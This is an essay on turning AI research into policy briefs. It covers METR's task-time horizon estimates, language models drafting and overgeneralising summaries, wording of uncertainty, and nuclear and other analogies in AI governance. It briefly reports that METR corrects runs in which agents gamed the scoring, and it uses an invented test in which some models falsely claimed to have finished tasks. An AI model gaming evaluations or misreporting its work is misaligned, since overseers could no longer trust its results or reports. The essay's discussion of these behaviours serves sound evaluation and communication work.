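A brief can explain METR's method in a few lines. People attempt each task, and METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, correct those scores, and fit the curve. To get the confidence interval, they repeat the calculation many times on randomly redrawn sets of tasks.

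The interval for Opus 4.5 was wide because only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite take a person eight hours or more. When a model completes most of the shorter tasks, METR has little evidence about where the model's limit lies.

On 29 January 2026, two days before the imaginary ministry's deadline, METR published new estimates from a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate rose by 31 minutes because METR tested the same model on different tasks, and that increase is tiny compared with the width of the interval. The useful change was that the upper end of the interval fell from about 20 hours to about 12. METR still had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

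The ministry's writer should replace the old figure and its interval but leave the advice unchanged. METR's table of new estimates gives only 50% horizons, so a brief that prints "320 minutes at 50%, 27 minutes at 80%" combines results from two different suites.

METR also revised the 320-minute estimate. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by varying amounts. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which could bring 320 minutes down to as low as 256. A brief that gives the date and the version of the suite lets readers check whether the number is still current.

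By May 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, and few came close. A brief about a model in this range should describe the horizon as longer than METR could reliably measure. The claim "AI can now do 20 hours of work" would have all the faults of the five-hour version and would also rely on a measurement that METR considers unreliable.

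The warning applies to that suite but not to every later one. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed tests for other AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

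The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time, meaning how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changes by less than 10% under every variation he tried. A systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a government planning for the next few years can rely on METR's chart more than a ministry deciding what one model may do this month. The planner still has to state which period the trend covers, because METR's January estimates imply a doubling about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR also notes that, with so few measured human times for the longer tasks, a consistent error in the estimates could make the recent acceleration look faster or slower than it was.

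Evidence from real jobs could change the ministry's conclusion, and some had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of AI agents inside the company, on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also depended heavily on the type of task, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

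The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that company data of this kind show that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly mislead people about what AI can do. He is right that the gap is large, since models from early 2026 already had 50% horizons of many hours on METR's suite. But the two sets of results come from different tasks, with success judged differently, and OpenAI was assessing its own agents. The results fit METR's own warnings about messy work better than the idea that the chart is wrong. A trial on the ministry's own software, with its own programmers judging the repairs, would be more useful to it than either set of results.

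### Options and the final check

The ministry could keep AI agents away from its software, let them propose repairs that a programmer approves, let them make small, reversible repairs without approval, or run a trial before choosing. METR's result is relevant to all four options but doesn't settle the choice, because METR did not measure what a failed repair would cost the ministry or how long a programmer would take to spot one.

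The options need a section separate from the findings. "The model fails too often to work unsupervised" merges a measurement with a judgment about acceptable risk. It is clearer to write under findings that METR's curve implies failure on one in five 27-minute tasks, and under options that the author considers this failure rate too high for unsupervised repairs. A minister who accepts more risk can then disagree with the author and still use the finding.

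The last step is to send the text to the people who did the research. Wu and colleagues accepted a published brief into their collection only if the scientific paper's authors had written it, because they considered such briefs to reflect authentic expert interpretation. When someone else writes the brief, a check by the researchers is the next best option. METR's note shows how much they can catch, since it warns against all the mistakes readers could make if told that "AI can now do five hours of work".

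A narrow question, such as "Is there a case in which this sentence would be false?", gets a better answer than a request for comments. The researchers should check the findings, the numbers and the description of the method. They have no special authority over the policy options, and they may overrate their own result. If a result matters a great deal, the writer should also ask an outside statistician. ErnestScribbler and Fithian both found weaknesses in how METR converts human task times into time horizons.

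### When a language model drafts the brief

An office with no time to follow these steps will be tempted to give the paper to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues tested how well 13 language models could do the work. They built 18 tasks, most of them from their 85 pairs of papers and briefs, to cover the stages of writing a brief. The models had to continue or reorder passages, classify sentences (as a finding or a method, for example), summarise paragraphs, write single sections and whole briefs, and check claims against the paper.

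For tasks with definite answers, such as multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues used micro F1, a standard measure that equals the share of questions answered correctly when each has exactly one right answer. Written text was harder to score. Common automatic measures compare a draft with a reference text, either by counting shared words (ROUGE) or by comparing numerical representations of the words' meanings (BERTScore). Wu and colleagues show that both fail to capture the quality of a brief. For example, deleting "about half the time" from the two-sentence version of the METR finding makes it false, even though nearly all the words still match. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the drafts, using a scoring method they designed to agree with experts' judgments.

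Even the advanced models, such as Grok and DeepSeek-R1, left substantial room for improvement. Wu and colleagues describe four typical failures. The models omitted essential content, such as numbers, methods or context. They invented figures or causal claims. Their writing was too technical or too wordy for policy readers. Their recommendations were vague and weakly supported by the evidence.

To train three smaller models further, Wu and colleagues started with 5.6 million policy documents and found 140,000 candidate pairs in which a document cited a scientific paper. An OpenAI model picked out 639 good pairs and rewrote the policy texts to resemble briefs by experts. All three models improved after training on these pairs, and Gemma-27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored higher than the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

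Part of this gain may come from a style that language models score highly, since language models both rewrote the training examples and judged the drafts. The 20 briefs from a health journal lacked a clear policy problem or study section, so the OpenAI model also wrote some of their reference sections. The scores measure the quality of a text, not its effect on what policymakers do, which other researchers have studied in trials. The 13 models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may make fewer of these errors.

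The 85 pairs also cover a limited range of subjects. They come from journals on energy, climate, cities, sustainability and health, where a finding usually holds for a few years. But even a perfect chatbot summary of METR's January announcement would have given the ministry a number that METR corrected in March.

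## What simple wording and hedging do to a reader

Readers can misunderstand a brief even when every sentence in it is correct. They may give up at an unfamiliar term, trust an easy-to-read explanation too much, or take "likely" to mean something the writer didn't intend. Psychologists and communication researchers have measured these effects, mostly with texts about medicine, climate and official statistics. Most of the participants were members of the public, not policy staff. Advisers may react differently because they read evidence as part of their job and can call a researcher with questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which wordings cause problems than of how serious those problems would be in a ministry.

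### Technical terms, with and without definitions

Defining technical terms, as writers usually do, may not be enough. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans from an online panel three paragraphs on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Half read versions with ten technical terms in each three-sentence paragraph, and the other half read plain explanations in place of the terms. About half could also call up definitions by moving the mouse over underlined words.

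People who read the technical versions found them harder to process, rating them 4.57 on a seven-point scale of ease, against 5.27 for the plain versions. The definitions made no detectable difference. Those who found the text harder also resisted its message more, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less.

The effect of jargon through difficulty and resistance was only 0.11 points on the risk scale and 0.08 points on the support scale. Bullock and colleagues call the effects on risk and support large, but "large" describes how well their whole statistical model predicted people's answers. They also concede that their design can't show that difficulty caused resistance, and they did not measure how well people understood the text.

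Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* that jargon also weakened readers' sense of belonging to the science community, and with it their interest in science and their feeling of understanding it. This doesn't independently confirm the other paper's findings, because both papers used the same participants, according to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*. Shulman told Ohio State University that too many people think defining their terms is enough, but the experiment tested definitions that stayed hidden until the reader moved the mouse. A brief can put the explanation in the sentence itself, which is close to what the plain versions did. If policy staff need the term because it appears in a bill, the writer can explain the idea first and then name it.

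Evidence from workplaces is limited, but *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) describes an experiment in which jargon made employees feel less capable and less inclined to look for information or share it. An aide who reacts this way to a brief will probably not pass it on.

Jargon can also make a bad explanation more attractive. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* found that technical terms made explanations more satisfying even though they were harder to understand, because readers assumed the terms filled gaps in the reasoning. The effect shrank when people tried to produce an explanation themselves. Someone briefing an aide could therefore ask the aide to explain the finding back.

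### Easy texts and confident readers

Plain language may lead readers to rely too much on their own judgment, which psychologists call the "easiness effect". In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster compared how people responded to scientific claims after reading articles written for the public and articles written for experts. After the popular articles, people agreed with the claims more and were more confident that they understood the issue. They did not feel completely sure, but they were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert, according to the British Psychological Society. Scharrer's team believe that technical detail reminds readers how complex a subject is, while an easy text lets them feel they have mastered it.

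This would matter in a legislator's office, where an aide who has read a clear page on model evaluations and feels able to judge them may never call the people who ran them. But the study had only 73 participants and found a moderate effect, and Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* doubted that the result would hold up.

Later results are mixed. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports an online survey in which 1,192 people read a text with more or less jargon. The researchers could not reproduce the same harms from plain wording, but they found that plain wording made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned. In 2025, however, a team at the University of Cologne found the easiness effect with video summaries of studies. People who watched the simpler videos thought them more credible and felt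 better able to evaluate the study.

The Cologne participants also understood the simpler videos better, so some of their extra confidence was justified. The easiness effect is therefore a weak reason to keep a brief difficult, and a better reason to add a note on what the simple account leaves out and whom to ask about it. None of these experiments tested whether such a note would help.

### From "some models did" to "AI does"

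Simplifying can also change what a finding covers. Suppose a test found that "in March, three of eight models told the user they had finished a task when they had not." A summary might shorten this to "AI models claim to have finished tasks when they have not." The shorter version omits the date and the number of models, and it seems to apply to every model, including those nobody tested.

Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a general statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models widen findings this way. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion: generics, results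 in the present tense, and recommendations for action. In the example, a recommendation might be "Offices should not let AI models report on their own work."

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Meta's LLaMA 3.3. In one case, the original authors concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments, or none. LLaMA's summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

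Asking for accuracy made the results worse. When the models were told not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though the count for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Nobody knows why. An aide who adds "be accurate" to a request may trust the answer more even though it is no more accurate.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with medical experts who had written summaries for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. According to the paper's abstract, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain a broad conclusion. This simplification is wrong because the underlying figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares odds, and it overstates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. For example,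 LLaMA's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, although broad conclusions were only about four and a half times as common in its summaries (89 versus 20).

The paper also doesn't support the claim that Claude models avoid overgeneralising. It recommends them because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions from the 100 medical abstracts, twice as many as the abstracts contained. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, which was a significant difference. It would be equally careless to say that chatbots exaggerate science, because the researchers tested ten models, the newest in March 2025, mostly on medical research, and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true.

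Models that can't get past a journal's paywall may also overestimate the strength of a paper's findings because they see only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered only one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, but giving the chatbot the whole paper is a simple remedy.

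Readers interpret a generic differently depending on what they know about the field. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 people without postgraduate degrees and 240 with them. Different people saw each conclusion as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 points narrower.

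Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than the laypeople did, by about a third of a point and half a point respectively. The 39 experts from other fields did not differ significantly from the laypeople. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lawyer or a chemist may read "AI models deceive their users" much as a layperson would. Alignment researchers, who know how narrow most tests are, may not notice that their shorthand sounds universal.

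Using the past tense only partly solves the problem, because laypeople still took past-tense results to apply much more widely than the specialists did. However, participants found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording best reported a solid result, 64% of the people who chose one preferred "this study suggests", and only 6% preferred the bare generic. Several dismissed "might" as too vague to be informative. About half of ChatGPT-5's answers were the bare generic.

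### What readers hear in "very likely"

Findings about risk often include a probability, and words for probability are especially easy to misread. Calibrated language is meant to prevent this by tying each word to stated probabilities or grades of evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted seven such expressions for its 2007 report. "Very likely" meant a probability above 90%, and "likely" meant one above 66%.

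Dialogue Earth reported that the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports that used these expressions and estimate the probabilities the authors meant. The volunteers tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they differed widely from one another. Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

When readers interpret probabilities as closer to 50% than experts intended, they can miss the differences that matter most for a decision. A nearly certain result seems doubtful, and a remote danger seems more likely than the experts think. This bias could therefore make a reader underrate one warning about AI and overrate another.

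Putting a numerical range beside a probability word helps readers understand it, but many still misread it. Even with the ranges in view, only 40% of people in the international study gave a figure that matched the IPCC's definition, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own view of the event influence their answer, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. Adding numbers helped most with the most extreme words, doubling the share of correct readings, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

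Suppose the evaluators in the invented test also estimate a 95% probability that the next version of a model will make the same false claim at least once in 100 tasks. They could report this estimate in three ways.

| Version | Wording | Readings to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "It is very likely that the next version will do this." | About 20 readers in 100 think of a figure above 90%. Most of the others choose something lower, and 60% or 70% would not be unusual. |
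| Number | "There is a 95% probability that the next version will do this." | Most readers can repeat the figure, though some will adjust it towards what they already believed. |
| Both | "It is very likely (92–98%) that the next version will do this." | About 40 readers in 100 think of a figure above 90%. The rest are still mostly too low, but less widely scattered. |

These predictions are rough. The 40 is the result for the whole international study, and the 20 is based on the assumption that the doubling for extreme words applies here. The prediction for the number alone is an inference from Budescu's explanation.

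The third version also follows the advice Budescu gave to an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication. He suggested printing the range beside the word every time, and narrowing it when the data allow. For example, if "likely" normally covers 60–85%, authors could write "likely (65–75%)". The word helps readers who dislike numbers, and the range keeps them from substituting their own numbers. A phrase such as "cannot rule out" is even less informative than "likely", because it fits any probability above zero.

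### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the estimate with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

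The researchers combined the results of the first four experiments and expressed them in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. It may have lowered trust more partly because it was less informative, since "somewhat higher or lower" gives no amount.

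Readers should rely less on an uncertain estimate, so a lower score for trust in the number is not necessarily bad. Writers have more reason to worry about trust in the source, which the range did not measurably reduce.

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people read an article about the labour market on the BBC News website and answered questions about it. Those who saw unemployment given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In another of the experiments, the word "estimated" on its own made no difference to how uncertain people thought a number was, so a writer who relies on that word alone has not really conveyed the uncertainty.

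Readers were also poor at judging the size of a range. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from about 2 to 20 hours, would therefore need a sentence explaining that the interval is very wide and what that means for the decision.

*Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies risks from AI, condenses these results to the claim that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is good practical advice, but it is also a generic of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee counted. The experiments concerned facts about the present or past, such as unemployment and migration. Many of the disputed numbers about AI are forecasts, and van der Bles and colleagues point out that people tend to dislike uncertainty when making decisions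 about the future. A minister may well react worse to "between 5% and 40%" than a BBC reader did to "between 3.7% and 4.1%".

### When simplifying becomes falsifying

A short version of a finding is acceptable if the conclusions readers would naturally draw from it are true. It is false if it leads them to a conclusion the research does not support, even when the writer could defend each word.

In the invented test, a brief for a legislator can leave out the names of the eight models, the programming language of the tasks and the statistical method. It can also replace "propensity evaluation" with "a test of what the models tend to do". The reader loses detail and some ability to check the result, but isn't misled. A civil servant choosing which model to buy would still need the names. The brief can't leave out "three of eight", because readers will then assume that most or all models behave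 this way. It also has to keep any condition that produced the result. If the evaluators deliberately set impossible tasks, a reader who doesn't know this will expect the same behaviour in everyday work.

The date of a finding matters more in AI than in most of the medical research that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. A drug that worked in 2023 will probably work the same way in 2026, so changing "reduced" to "reduces" often does little harm. But a company may replace an AI model within months of a test, so "three in eight models do this" may be false by the summer. Adding the date and using the past tense, as in "In March, three of eight models did this", gives a sentence that will still be true in two years.

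A claim that is too broad is still too broad with a hedge added. "AI models may claim to have finished tasks when they have not" sounds cautious, but it covers every model and doesn't indicate how often this happens. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the overgeneralised summaries contained words such as "may" or "suggests". It is usually better to replace "may" with the number from the original research.

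## How metaphors and analogies carry assumptions into policy

Writers can also make alignment research easier to follow by comparing AI to something the reader already knows. An analogy has three parts: a known case, a claimed likeness between it and a new case, and a conclusion that the writer carries over to the new case. A metaphor works much the same way but usually leaves the conclusion unstated.

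Campaigners have argued to UK lawmakers that AI resembles other high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and that AI companies should therefore have to prove first that their products are safe, as companies in those industries must. The argument is short and easy to repeat in a debate, but a critic can attack every step.

The analogy between AI and aviation is weak on evidence. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes, but researchers have no comparable record for loss of control over AI. The House of Lords Library notes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents. One can argue that this uncertainty is a reason for caution without comparing AI to aviation. The analogy is also weak because a frontier model has no fixed use. Regulators can test an airliner for carrying passengers, but one customer may use a model to draft letters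 while another uses the same model to look for security flaws.

The claim about existing industries is too strong, because regulators don't demand proof of safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that nuclear companies have to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Some dangerous products don't need approval at all. Carmakers in the United States, for example, certify their own vehicles.

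Even if AI were like aviation, the same rule might have a different effect. An aircraft maker can run tests that regulators accept, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour, so a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome one. ControlAI, García Martínez's organisation, drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But the aviation comparison supports licensing much better than prohibition, since aviation regulators approve aircraft as well as grounding them.

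### Product, weapon or mind

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups. The first two describe what AI is (a black box, a brain) and how it works ("autocomplete on steroids", an evolutionary process). The next two describe how people use it (as an adviser or a substitute for workers) and what it does to society (polluting the information people rely on, or taking decisions out of their hands). The fifth describes how people relate to it, such as treating it as a tool, an animal or a slave.

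The choice of comparison makes some laws seem more natural than others. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make a nerve agent.

If AI is a *product*, lawyers will ask whether this one is defective and turn to safety standards and the maker's liability. Maas notes that this approach can miss risks that arise during a model's development, as well as harms to fundamental rights that don't look like consumer harms. If AI is a *weapon*, publishing the weights is proliferation, and the state should control who can get them. That fits the nerve agent case, but not the homework or accounting that many people would use the same model for. If AI is a *mind*, lawmakers may ask whether it is conscious, whether it has a claim to good treatment, and perhaps whether it should have legal personhood. They could then overlook the company's responsibility for publishing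 the weights.

Lawyers already argue over such comparisons. In US copyright cases, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A collage maker may need permission to use the pictures, but an inspector probably doesn't. Similarly, if courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, the company behind it might get some of the protection US law gives websites for what other people post. If courts decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the company may be liable for any false statement it makes.

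Plain definitions also contain assumptions, so avoiding metaphors doesn't remove the problem. One study that Maas cites found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance, which might turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. Aspen Digital found that drafters often copy definitions from one law to another, unchanged or with light changes, with little visibility into the assumptions behind them.

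### The nuclear analogy

People who want international control of AI often compare it to nuclear technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI counterpart to the US agency that regulates nuclear power plants, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as an example to follow when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

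Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement compares how much priority these risks deserve. It doesn't compare the technologies or name an institution to copy, so a reader who takes it as support for an "IAEA for AI" is drawing a conclusion that isn't in the statement.

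Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The table shows the best-known borrowings, though some proposals also use models from other fields, such as the IPCC.

| Nuclear precedent | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| IAEA | An international body that sets safety standards and monitors compliance |
| Manhattan Project | A government-led programme to build advanced AI |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Research organised along similar lines |
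| Non-Proliferation Treaty | "NPT+": advanced AI for a limited number of countries, with rules on its use and shared benefits |
| Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan for peaceful nuclear technology | "Chips for Peace": regulation at home, shared benefits, and restricted supplies for countries that don't take part |
| Mutual assured destruction | "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction": rivals deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack AI infrastructure |

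Critics object that AI development is much more diffuse than nuclear development. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. AI is also software, so anyone can copy published weights and cheaply remove the safeguards with further training, whereas intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing a shipment of reactor parts or centrifuges.

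Civilian use is a further problem for the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero argue that there are hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear work, because power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessed plutonium. No such line exists for an AI system that can help one person design a drug and another a neurotoxin. The contrast is real but less sharp than they suggest, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian reactors.

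AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. The article concedes that superintelligence might be different. That is a large concession, because several of the nuclear-inspired proposals are about superintelligence.

The main disagreement is over whether AI has an equivalent of uranium. Klyman and Piliero think advanced chips come close, because few countries can make them and nobody can train a leading model without them. AI Frontiers disagrees, citing large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, the likelihood that Chinese manufacturers will catch up, and better algorithms that get more out of each chip. Hatz summarises the work of researchers who argue that chips give governments some control because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. These researchers also admit that chips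 are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model's weights. The analogy is therefore more useful for deciding who may train the largest models than for controlling a model after its release.

The sceptics' analogies need the same scrutiny. Klyman and Piliero recommend learning from the Biological Weapons Convention, although they note that it has no global agency for inspection or enforcement. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear model largely because AI is a general-purpose technology, then lists the US Food and Drug Administration among better models. But that agency approves a drug for stated uses, which is hard to do for a technology with thousands of uses.

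The lesson people draw from a nuclear analogy also depends on which part of nuclear history they have in mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is less like nuclear war than nuclear winter, in which harm spreads through global systems in uncertain and complex ways. Someone who accepts that comparison would worry less about a single catastrophic event and more about disinformation and social division.

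### What a flawed analogy can still teach

Hatz accepts most of the mismatches but argues that the comparison is still useful for purposes other than copying an institution, such as borrowing concepts. For example, researchers combined theories of arms races and patent races to model competition over AI, and found that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner.

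The nuclear case can also show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. A plan that froze the current ranking of AI powers would probably meet the same objection. Soviet spies also got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, so an AI developer shouldn't count on a lead long enough to leave safety work until the last moment.

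Finally, Hatz argues that the history makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered giving up national control of the bomb. This is the weakest of the three uses, because the fact that statesmen considered an idea is not evidence that it would work, and this one failed.

Hatz concludes that the comparison's "scholarly utility is clear". Her selection rules make that conclusion more likely, because she included only works that engage with nuclear history or theory and make recommendations for AI. This excluded anyone who examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend. Her defence also applies to careful studies, which have room to explain why the Baruch Plan failed. A minister who hears only "we need an IAEA for AI" gets a model to copy but doesn't hear about the problems with it.

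### "Grown, not built" and "black box"

The phrase "grown, not built", which García Martínez recommends, is also a comparison. A gardener plants and waters a seed but doesn't decide where each leaf will go. Developers likewise don't set a model's weights by hand, so they may be surprised by what it does. The comparison is accurate in this respect, and it corrects the common belief that a programmer typed in every answer.

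Saying that an AI model is "grown" compares it to a plant, but a seed already contains instructions for the plant. A model starts with weights that are mostly random numbers, and what it becomes depends on its developers' choices. The metaphor can make a harmful model seem like nobody's fault. It can also make training seem unstoppable, although the company can switch off the chips.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends almost the opposite message. It advises advocates to explain that people select and clean the data, design and test the system, and interpret the results. This emphasizes human responsibility but can exaggerate how much control those people have. An explainer can include both the developers' role and the limits of their control: "Developers choose what a model learns from and what training rewards, but they can't fully predict what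 it will learn."

A "black box" is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. The term is fair in one respect, because researchers don't yet understand the inner workings of large models well enough to check their goals. But anyone with the weights can look inside and read every number. The difficulty is understanding what the numbers do together. The term also confuses this scientific problem with commercial secrecy. A company may be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer, but it can disclose what tests it ran and what data it used. Maas warns that "black box" can hide the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to change. An aide should therefore ask whether nobody knows the answer or the company won't give it, because a law can directly fix only the second problem.

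Some readers will also think of an aircraft's black box, which records what happened so that investigators can explain a crash. To them, the term suggests almost the opposite of what the researcher means.

### What the experiments found

Advice about loaded wording assumes that wording changes what people think. There is less evidence for this than the advice suggests, and it concerns students or members of the public, not policy staff.

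FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to avoid metaphors implying that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. One fear is that such language shifts blame from companies to machines. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested this with 122 students at the University of South Carolina. They read about "Dr. A.I.", a model that gave dangerous medical advice, after which one person died. In one version, the AI tried to help and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed the AI as a tool, and it "generated" the recommendation. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

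The average blame ratings hardly differed. The AI scored 49.9 when the text presented it as an agent and 49.1 when it was presented as a tool. The company scored 72.1 and 69.3, so presenting the AI as an agent slightly increased the company's blame instead of reducing it, as feared. The researchers argue that the averages are not very informative, because many answers clustered at 0, 50 or 100. In a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI, those with little experience blamed the AI more when it was presented as an agent (p = 0.032), while more experienced students tended to blame it less. This is weak evidence that such language shifts blame from the company to the AI. A better reason to write "the company's model produced" instead of "the AI decided" is that it is more accurate, and some companies have already tried to deny legal responsibility for the information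 their AI systems give people.

Metaphors may not persuade people much either. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) ran three experiments with 331, 301 and 608 Americans. Participants read a newspaper article calling for the United Nations to send troops into a conflict between two fictional countries. Depending on the version, the region would be "involved" in war (literal), "trapped" in it (a familiar metaphor) or "entangled" in it (a less familiar one).

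The familiar metaphors had no direct effect on support for the policy in any of the experiments. In the largest, preregistered experiment, the unfamiliar metaphors reduced agreement to 4.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 for the literal text. The abstract sounds more positive because it emphasises small indirect effects, in which novelty made people like the text more, which in turn increased their support for the policy. The metaphors were single words in an article about war, and a full analogy such as "an IAEA for AI", which names an institution to copy, might have a stronger effect.

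In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health. But most of the "virus" group still preferred law enforcement.

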